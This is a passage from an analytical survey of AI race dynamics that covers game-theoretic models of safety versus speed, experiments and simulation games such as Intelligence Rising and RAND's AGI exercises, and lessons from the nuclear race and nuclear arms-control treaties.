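The largest improvement comes from making it less bad to lose, for example by guaranteeing the loser a share of the benefits. Companies also have more reason to cooperate when they believe a race is more dangerous. Nobody should make a race more dangerous for that purpose, but if companies underestimate the danger, correcting their mistake encourages them to cooperate.

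The factors also affect one another. A company that is open about its plans gives its rivals more reason to trust it, and if they then cooperate, it has more reason to trust them. Distrust can grow in the same way. Askell and colleagues think close competition makes matters worse, because a company that cuts corners has a better chance of getting ahead.

They ask why drug companies, which also benefit from being first, don't abandon safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make unsafe products expensive. Self-regulation can also help, but it works better when an authority backs it. The American nuclear power industry's inspection body has a better reputation than a similar programme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator can impose penalties. Lawsuits are less useful for deterring an AI catastrophe, since a company can't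 pay more in damages than it has.

The 2019 analysis has its own simplifications, since companies can cooperate to different degrees, cut corners without realising it, or disagree about whether somebody has broken an agreement. Other models let each side choose how much effort to put into safety, rather than only whether to race or hold back. Askell and colleagues also assume at least a moderate first-mover advantage, which they say may not exist.

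### What the games leave out

Political parties and companies within a state have their own incentives. Roussel and colleagues point out that a governing party in the United States is also trying to win the next election, which may lead it to do things that are bad for the country in the long run. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model (*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, 2026), firms race once there are more than a certain number of them, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. A country could therefore end up racing even if its leaders would prefer mutual restraint, unless they could control its companies.

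The payoffs are also assumptions, and the answer can depend heavily on them. If a catastrophe is scored at −100, mutual restraint is better than racing alone once the chance of catastrophe passes about 5.5%. At −50 the threshold is 10%, and at −1,000 it is 0.6%. Nobody can measure how many times worse human extinction is than living under a rival's rule, so two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about which game describes the race.

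The possibility of lasting dominance is the hardest problem for cooperation that relies on repeated play, because a country that cheats and wins permanently faces no later round in which its rival could retaliate. The loser also couldn't enforce a promise to share the benefits. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies James Fearon's 1995 theory that rational states may fight because they can't commit to keeping a bargain, and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. Askell and colleagues also note that very fast progress would make the choice more like a single round. Rivals that want to rely on the threat of retaliation therefore have to start cooperating while they both still expect many more rounds.

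## Models and simulation games of how a race affects safety

A second group of models covers how careful rivals choose to be when they fail to agree and end up racing. In these models, developers can trade safety for speed in small steps. Researchers have also run experiments and simulation games in which people play the developers or the governments behind them.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known of these models, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't,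 everybody suffers a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the maximum capability, *µ*, is large, the more skilled team usually wins whatever precautions it takes, but if *µ* is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by taking fewer precautions.

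Suppose there are two teams, enmity and *µ* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. Both start at 80% safety. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.008. The added danger matters only in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The team therefore benefits from the cut, and its rival reasons in the same way. Both keep cutting until they reach 50% safety, where the gain and loss from a further cut are equal.

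The race then ends in disaster half the time. Neither team has improved its chance of winning, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would be if both had been completely safe.

When teams know nobody's capability, their safety equals *µ* divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of all three formulas for a few cases.

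| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if they know only their own | Risk if they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

More teams usually mean more danger. A team with four rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. The exception is a race in which skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and five teams are rarely all weak at once. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1% for five.

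In Armstrong and colleagues' model, less enmity between teams never makes the race more dangerous. They suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. Merging also reduces the number of teams. But the model includes only the risk of an accident, so it can't show whether the benefit of merging outweighs the concentration of power that Hadshar and Davidson feared from a single project.

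### Why knowing more can be dangerous

The paper surprisingly finds that information makes the race more dangerous. If teams know everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, but it has to cut safety enough to discourage the runner-up from overtaking it. Suppose that enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose 80% safety, the runner-up could win by choosing slightly less than 50%, and would prefer an almost even chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 30%, where the runner-up could win only by abandoning safety altogether. The smaller the lead, the more safety the leader has to give up, so a team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

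The information in the model is about capability, so the result is a reason for caution about publishing how close a company is to AGI. It has little bearing on calls for other kinds of transparency, such as an incident hotline. The model has no place for information about a rival's accidents or safety tests, because no team can offer to be careful on condition that its rival is careful too. A verified slowdown involves information about both capability and safety. If the agreement collapsed, each side would still know how far the other had got, and that knowledge would be most dangerous then.

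Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that teams were effectively ignorant even of their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now test their models constantly, so the realistic options are that teams know only their own capability or that they know everyone's. Neither is safer in every case in the table. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, knowing everyone's capability lowers the risk from 56% to 42% when *µ* is 1, but raises it from 19% to 23% when *µ* is 2.

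Openness looks better in a later model. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing to use a dangerous military technology. When states learn about each other's capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and cut safety drastically. The first effect is usually stronger, so states usually run less risk when they know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own. In the model, races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

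Ignorance can also lead a state to overestimate its rival. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, the state may then invest too much in capability and create more risk than it would with full information. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China is not racing to AGI, better information about Chinese projects would give Americans less reason to hurry. But the same information could do harm if it showed that the two countries were nearly even.

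### When safer technology doesn't make a race safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that, unlike Armstrong's teams, can gain by waiting, because they may learn more about the technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and in every period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it is past the first level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but a higher risk of a disaster that both states would suffer. A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and can use it without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by between 0 and 1, depending on its enmity.

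When the most powerful version is safer, each deployment is less dangerous, but states are more willing to deploy it. Stafford and colleagues call the second effect risk compensation, and it sometimes outweighs the first.

In their example with an enmity of 0.3, one state starts a level ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states can settle into waiting, deploying only the weaker version and only if the follower catches up. If the chance is below about 17%, both immediately deploy the most powerful version they have.

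On the example's figures, a race in which each deployment carries a 21% risk ends in disaster about 4% of the time. If engineers reduce the risk per deployment to 16%, the race ends in disaster about 17% of the time. Even reducing it to just over 5%, the lowest value in the example, would leave the total risk at about 5%, slightly higher than before anyone improved the technology. These results assume that the states settle on the safest stable pattern of behaviour available to them, which real governments may not manage.

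A partial solution to a safety problem can do harm if it leads people to use something they were too frightened to use before. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have held back partly because they fear terrible mistakes. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety method until it reduces the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version of the technology safer so that states choose it instead.

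This complicates the argument by Rendall and colleagues that a country should give its rivals any method it finds for aligning AI. The complication is smallest between highly hostile states, which may already be willing to deploy the most dangerous version. In that case, making it safer simply reduces the risk. The model therefore gives more support to sharing safety research with a determined rival than with a hesitant one.

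It also describes how the size of a lead affects safety. A follower that is hopelessly behind gives up, and one that has caught up can often afford to be careful, because it might be the first to master the technology. The dangerous follower is one that hates the thought of losing and is just capable enough to win with technology it doesn't understand. It cuts corners on safety, and the leader may then rush to finish before the follower causes a disaster.

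This matters to anyone who wants to keep China slightly behind. Export controls might produce this kind of follower if they left China six months behind, able to build advanced AI and convinced that losing would be a catastrophe, but would not if they left it ten years behind. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their model to decide which country to help or hinder, and think it may be better to reduce enmity. In the model, higher enmity either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged.

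This conclusion about close races differs from Armstrong's, in which a leader that knows its rival is close takes hardly any precautions. They differ because two equal rivals both have a reason to wait if a few more months would teach developers how to make AGI safely, but neither does if the months would teach them nothing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is still a draft, though its main results also hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it and when there are more than two states.

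### When regulation helps

The length of a race also affects how safely developers behave. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) use evolutionary game theory, which follows a population of players who tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. Some developers in the model always take precautions, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Developers who skip precautions save money and move faster, but risk a setback that wipes out all their earnings.

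In a short race, the final prize matters far more than anything developers earn along the way. Suppose careless developers work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. If everyone is careless, prizes arrive 1.5 times as often, but a developer keeps its prize only if it avoids a setback. The two effects cancel when the risk of a setback is 33%. Above that, developers as a group would do better if they were all careful.

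Developers don't all become careful when the risk reaches 33%, because a careless developer takes the prize from careful rivals. If a developer meets careful and careless rivals equally often, being careful earns it half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. Being careless earns it the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, which is three times as much on average. A careless developer is also faster, which raises that to 4.5 times. Careful behaviour therefore spreads only if a careless developer's risk of a setback is above 78%, which leaves it less than a 1 in 4.5 chance of avoiding one.

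Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps between those two figures, where careless behaviour spreads even though it leaves developers worse off. Above 78%, developers are careful without regulation. Below 33%, a rule against cutting corners slows innovation that would have left developers better off, even after counting setbacks. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of the group's later work, reports that punishing all unsafe behaviour reduces carelessness where that is a problem, but also holds back useful innovation where the risk is low.

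In a long race, the income from each step matters more than a distant prize, and careful strategies tend to take over. Sometimes they spread so far that developers would benefit from taking more risks. Always being careful works best against careless developers if inspectors often catch them, but copying the rival's last move works better if inspectors seldom do. A regulator using this model would need to know how far away the prize was, which is one of the things AI experts disagree about most.

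The model suits ordinary AI products better than AGI because it doesn't count harm to anyone outside the race. In its basic version, only the careless developer suffers the setback, though the results also hold if the other racers share the damage. It may be reasonable for a start-up to take a 30% chance of losing its investment, but not for an AGI developer to take a 30% chance of causing human extinction.

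### More companies and more compute

The 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues covers markets with many companies, each dividing limited resources between speed and safety. As more companies join, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

Giving each company more compute always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many companies are racing. When there are few, extra compute makes AGI safer, because companies that expect to gain from AGI have something to protect. But it makes AGI more dangerous when there are so many companies that they race at an expected loss. A limit on compute could therefore backfire in a market with only a few developers. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with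 support for those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. This combination would raise concerns about a cartel.

The model also suggests that a company can slow its rivals down by convincing them that it will invest more in safety and move more cautiously, because they then feel less pressure and become more cautious too. A public AGI project that put safety first could have a similar effect. This contradicts the common assumption that rivals will keep going at the same speed whatever a careful developer does. But the commitment has to be credible, which it isn't if the company can quietly abandon it.

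Bueno de Mesquita also concludes that a company may support rules for the whole industry because they let it keep up without sacrificing safety. Such support is then little evidence of how public-spirited the company is. It also doesn't have to be a trick to harm competitors, which is what some of Amodei's critics suspect.

The United States and China are accelerating AGI development while acknowledging that it could be catastrophic, even though investors facing great uncertainty should wait, according to standard theory. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan explains this as a contest to pre-empt a rival, in which the losses from failure can far exceed the money invested.

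These models are useful for working out what follows from a set of assumptions, and some of the results, like the danger of a partial safety fix, would be hard to guess. But we can't use them to measure how dangerous the real race is, because the percentages above depend heavily on the enmity between the competitors and the value of *µ*. Nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and DeepSeek or knows the right value of *µ*.

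Most of the models also assume that being first is very valuable and that safety work slows development, so their agreement that competition is dangerous is not independent evidence that it is. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all arms races, and that AI need not develop that way. Laboratories could, for example, share safety benchmarks or agree to spread extraordinary profits more widely. If safety work also made AI more useful, as learning from human feedback did for chatbots, a company would sometimes gain customers by being careful, and the trade-off between safety and speed would be smaller.

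### People playing the race

People may not behave as the models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play rival technology companies online, and analysed the choices of 338 players. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won a 100-unit prize, but risked losing everything. That risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

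The experiment supported neither prediction that the two researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose safe development significantly more often than those facing 60%, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The rules may explain the first result, that many people cut corners. In a nine-round race against a rival who always played safe, a single unsafe round won the whole prize instead of half of it. Even when the maximum risk was 90%, that round added only a 10% risk of losing everything, so cutting corners once was a good bet in all three versions of the game.

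The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players imitated their rivals. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimated effect of a lead was the opposite.

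Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these later findings were exploratory and can't establish that one player's choice caused the other's. They also built an evolutionary model with an additional kind of player, who starts unsafely and then copies the rival. This strategy does best at the middle level of risk, but starting safely and then copying does better at the highest level. The model reproduces the broad pattern in the experiment, and fits best when players only slightly favour the strategies that earn more, so their choices are noisier.

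The players were members of the public, 44% of them from South Africa, and had at most a small payment at stake, so the experiment is not evidence of how the board of an AI company behaves. It is some evidence that carelessness spreads by imitation, as the models assume. If it does, one company's visible restraint would be valuable for its influence on other companies as well as for its effect on the company's own products.

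Simulation games recruit people who know the subject and give them more realistic choices. In the best-known, *Intelligence Rising*, teams typically represent technology companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. Facilitators had run 43 games over four years when the designers published the lessons in 2024. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that companies in the games generally began to race, and often stressed safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI. The designers also concluded that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

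Players who had come to learn about the dangers of AI often raced anyway. But these lessons draw on what facilitators noticed across the games, which is weaker evidence than a count of how many games ended in cooperation. The designers also decided which teams existed, what each could see and how powerful AI became. If they believed that races are dangerous and wrote rules that rewarded speed, the players' behaviour partly reflects that belief. The games are more useful for exploring how a crisis might develop than for estimating how often one would.

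RAND has run more AGI games than any other group that has published results. Girven, who works on them, describes 52 runs of nine different crises in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play by policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Each run lasted two hours, so a typical one had about 13 players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total since then in the hundreds. Many of these games were not about a race. For example, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report ten exercises about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants, including senior officials.

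*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the game closest to an AGI race. Participants played advisers to the American president. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed what it considered the threshold for AGI and asked for government support.

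Participants' recommendations depended mainly on what they feared. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those who emphasised the dangers of AI were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. Many also wanted the government to be able to verify for itself any claim to have reached AGI and to judge how long the advantage would last.

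This is roughly what the models predict, since fear of a shared disaster favours restraint and a large prize favours racing. It also suggests that an independent technical assessment could make cooperation more likely. An American president whose advisers can't tell whether AGI brings lasting dominance may act as if it does, and an assessment could prevent that mistake if it was ready before the crisis.

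Six runs are too few to tell how often officials would choose an entente. The scenario also assumes that China has decided to race, which many specialists doubt, so it leaves out the possibility that the race is a misunderstanding. Because the participants were all advising the American side, the game could show when Americans might offer China a deal, but not whether China would accept.

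## Lessons drawn from the nuclear race and nuclear arms control

Nobody can test the assumptions behind the models and games against a real AGI race, so people on every side also look to history, especially that of nuclear weapons. Supporters of an American lead point out that the United States built the bomb before Nazi Germany could. Critics of racing reply that Germany had already given up. Advocates of an agreement cite the treaties the superpowers signed, while sceptics note how long those took and how many have since collapsed.

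### The race against Germany

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. By the end of April 1939 the German war office had a secret fission project. That August the physicists Leo Szilárd and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a bomb was possible, and he set up a committee that achieved little. Byers, in *Fermi and Szilard*, dates the joint American and British project to late 1941, after the physicist Mark Oliphant drew American physicists' attention to British work on a bomb. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that the project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and used 0.4% of American GDP in 1944.

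Germany decided against a similar effort in June 1942. Its armaments minister and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the armed forces needed the workers and materials elsewhere. The Allies did not know this. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found physicists' papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to completing a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat soon left Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, because the reason for the project had gone, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

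By then the project had spent more than half of its eventual budget, and the war with Japan had given it another purpose. Szilárd later recalled that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, thought Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars.

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl call the Manhattan Project a mistaken sprint in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). They argue that it brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner and gave the Soviet Union secrets to steal, without deterring Hitler. They accept that the scientists were right to urge a sprint in 1942, given what was known to them then. Ord also thinks racing was reasonable. Germany had committed itself earlier than the United States, spent more on its V-2 rockets than the Americans spent on the bomb, and reached one milestone in reactor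 research three months before the Americans did.

The Allies' worse failure was that they didn't find out sooner how far the German programme had got. They repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water for its reactors, yet did surprisingly little spying on the programme itself. In late 1942 some American scientists feared that Germany might already have a working reactor and could use its waste to poison Allied food. By mid-1943 they had begun theoretical work on radioactive poisons, before deciding that Germany was unlikely to use them. But better information on the German side could have made things worse. Ord thinks Germany would very likely have expanded its programme in 1942 if it had known how far the Americans had got.

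It is also unclear how much the world would have gained if the Americans had not rushed to build the bomb. *reflections on making the atomic bomb*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bomb would have been built several years later, but probably by several countries at about the same time. That might have been more dangerous than a brief American monopoly, or it might have made an agreement easier to negotiate.

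### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was building a large lead in intercontinental missiles and might use it for blackmail or a surprise attack. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about missile production. The US Army and Navy had doubts, but their views had little influence. In 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while the United States had about forty. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the American rush to build missiles sped up the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning.

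The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s even after learning that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles, just as Los Alamos had kept working after the discovery in Strasbourg that Germany had no atomic bomb. A false belief about a rival can start a race, but by the time anyone corrects it, the project may have a budget, a workforce and other uses. Better information about Chinese projects would therefore help Americans most before they commit to policies that assume a race, and they have already adopted several such policies.

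Belfield and Ruhl chose two cases in which the fear turned out to be wrong, and they do not claim that every sprint is mistaken. American officials made the opposite mistake about the Soviet atomic bomb, which arrived much sooner than most of them expected. Trachtenberg (2020) recalls in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* that in the 1970s the strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed the common view that the United States had driven the arms race. Wohlstetter showed that American forecasts in the 1960s had often underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. The history therefore supports checking whether a rival is racing rather than assuming that it isn't.

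### What secrecy achieved

Szilárd also tried to prevent a race by keeping discoveries secret. Katja Grace, who later led the large survey of AI researchers, studied this campaign for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Szilárd secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, which neither kept the idea from others nor alerted the military. Persuading other scientists not to publish worked better for a while. In March 1939 Szilárd and Edward Teller outvoted Enrico Fermi, who wanted to publish, and Fermi accepted the result. But Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to withhold its results, and its papers led several countries to start weapons programmes.

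Ord argues that when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. This applies equally to AI developers. Joliot-Curie's decision to publish his fission research in Paris supports the argument, although his silence might not have delayed the race for long. Once physicists knew about fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and J. Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week.

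People sometimes credit Szilárd with a bigger success, turning Germany away from graphite reactors. Fermi agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used to slow neutrons in a reactor, and Germany rejected graphite and relied on heavy water, which the Allies could sabotage. Ord thinks the secrecy probably caused this, but Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) give good reason to doubt it in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime measurements and found that German graphite contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons, than any that Fermi's team considered. The Americans could make theirs from unusually pure petroleum coke. Park and colleagues conclude that German scientists were right to consider their own graphite impractical. Grace thought Szilárd's efforts had probably slowed Germany somewhat, but that this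 might have made little difference because its programme was so far behind for other reasons.

Secrecy also failed to protect the American lead. Soviet spies obtained thousands of pages on the bomb, and historians often estimate that they saved the Soviet programme one or two years. Ord infers that even an AI developer with security as tight as Los Alamos had might lose key ideas within two months to two years. That would leave it little time for safety work after a breakthrough, so researchers need to work on safety from the start. The Soviet Union had the unusual advantage of many communist sympathisers abroad, but an AI company has to protect its secrets without the powers of a wartime government.

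### The Baruch Plan

The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 quickly made radical ideas respectable. In March 1946 a State Department committee, advised by Oppenheimer and other experts, proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear plants. The committee thought inspecting national plants would not be enough. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that none would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. Countries could still run power stations under licence, and the United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

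President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Baruch made the committee's proposal tougher. Under his version, no country could veto punishment for a violation, and punishment might include an atomic attack. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Williams (2005) recounts for the Carnegie Endowment that Baruch, in his speech on 14 June, offered the world "a choice between the quick and the dead".

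Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. *Pravda* asked why Baruch's plan let the Americans keep making bombs through most of the process. Moscow also feared that inspectors would identify targets for an attack and that an international authority would in practice be American. Henry Wallace, Truman's own secretary of commerce, thought the order of the steps was unfair because the Soviet Union's only leverage was American ignorance of its research and uranium, and Baruch wanted it to reveal both before Washington decided whether to continue.

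In December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet participation, so the Soviet abstention amounted to a veto.

*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would benefit humanity. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) draws a more practical lesson, that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than putting a dangerous technology under one monopoly. The later success of more limited agreements supports this. That conclusion is a reason to doubt proposals for a single global AGI project, but not necessarily proposals for a verified slowdown.

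Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why governments considered such radical control. The bomb frightened people, a terrible war had discredited ordinary politics, new international institutions were appearing, and prominent scientists supported the idea. But many powerful supporters were lukewarm. Baruch wanted an agreement only on his own terms, and Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946. After that, both governments negotiated mainly for propaganda.

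They think the failure had too many causes for better diplomacy to have prevented it. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have seemed to Moscow like a threat to its survival. The Americans relied on the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army, and Stalin was determined to have one. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. An agreement might have been possible if the two countries had been equally strong, or if Stalin had died in 1945 and a more accommodating leader had replaced him.

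Zaidi and Dafoe warn against concluding too much from a single case. Still, a follower would understandably reject a plan that requires it to reveal its secrets before the leader gives up its advantage. *AI 2040* avoids part of the problem because its inspections apply to both sides.

The episode also tempers the hope, shared by many of the experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations, that an AI accident would bring countries together. Few events could be more shocking than the destruction of two cities. The bombings led to serious proposals within months, but the superpowers did not sign a treaty limiting nuclear weapons activities until 1963.

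Secrecy made the American position worse. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually estimated that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. His estimate relied partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which other officials could not question because they did not know about it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. A government that expects a long monopoly has little reason to bargain it away, so anyone deciding whether to negotiate over AI needs to know the assumptions behind any estimate of how far China lags.

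In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was used and starting talks on controlling it. Ord writes that Bohr persuaded Roosevelt but that Churchill blocked the plan. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Bohr only thought he had persuaded Roosevelt, who mainly came away suspecting that Bohr might be a security risk. An agreement that Roosevelt and Churchill signed that September supports their account, because it rejected the idea and called for inquiries into Bohr's activities. In hindsight, the offer would have given up little, since Soviet spies already had many of the secrets, but nobody can know whether Stalin would have accepted.

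Some Americans, including several generals, wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted Washington to threaten a preventive war. The government held back partly because the public was tired of war, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe, and the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947. It also knew too little about Soviet nuclear sites to choose targets. Zaidi and Dafoe think accurate intelligence on Soviet progress might have made an attack more likely, which is a warning for anyone relying on the threat of sabotage to deter rivals.

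### Agreements that worked for a time

Arms control made progress once governments stopped trying to abolish the bomb. As *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) recounts, the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in 1961 that countries could remain enemies and still use treaties and informal measures to make war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for.

| Agreement | Length of talks | What made it possible | Main means of checking |
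|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nearly 5 years | The Cuban missile crisis and a decision to leave out underground tests | Air sampling and other detection from a distance |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | About 3 years | A shared interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb | International inspectors |
| Strategic arms limits, 1972 | 2½ years | Rough parity and better satellites | Satellites |
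| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | 6 years, including a 16-month break | A change of Soviet policy under Mikhail Gorbachev | Inspectors at bases and factories |

Talks on a test ban began in 1958 and soon stalled over inspection. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted at least seven visits a year to suspicious sites, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments and gave them a reason to compromise. In July 1963 they agreed on a treaty in less than two weeks by limiting the ban to tests in the air, in space and under water, where each could detect violations without entering the other's territory.

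The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep the bomb and required every other member to go without it. In return, the others gained access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, check that civilian material is not used in weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, along with American promises to defend allies. But the inspectors concentrated on declared sites and missed Iraq's secret programme, which came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. A stronger inspection agreement followed in 1997. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

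By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, so a freeze no longer meant accepting inferiority. One agreement froze the number of launchers, and another restricted missile defences. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. ControlAI sees the talks behind these agreements as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate on existential matters, and credits them with preparing the way for later arms reductions.

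The 1987 treaty went further and eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could visit bases at short notice, and each side stationed some permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. A complete ban also made checking easier, because finding a single missile would prove a violation. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, so countries can agree to unequal cuts if the government giving up more wants a treaty enough, as Gorbachev's did.

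These agreements support the case for narrow deals between rivals, but they also show how rivals keep competing in ways the deals don't restrict. After 1963 both superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more than before. After 1972 they fitted more warheads to each missile, because the agreement limited launchers but not warheads. A cap on training compute could similarly encourage companies to put more effort into efficient methods or into running finished models for longer on each problem.

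The role of parity in the 1972 arms control agreements weakens the case for negotiating with China from a large lead, and it supports Salib's view that China will not agree to permanent second place. But if talks fail, a close race is also the most dangerous kind in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. A close race may therefore make an AI agreement both easier to reach and more urgent.

Diplomats may have less time to negotiate over AI than they had for nuclear weapons. If talks began in January 2027 and took as long as those for the 1987 treaty, they would end around the beginning of 2033, after the median date the American security practitioners gave for human-level AI. If they took as long as the talks before the 1972 agreements, they would end in mid-2029. The final round of test-ban talks in 1963 was fast partly because experts had already spent five years studying how to detect nuclear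 tests, which supports preparing AI verification early.

### After New START

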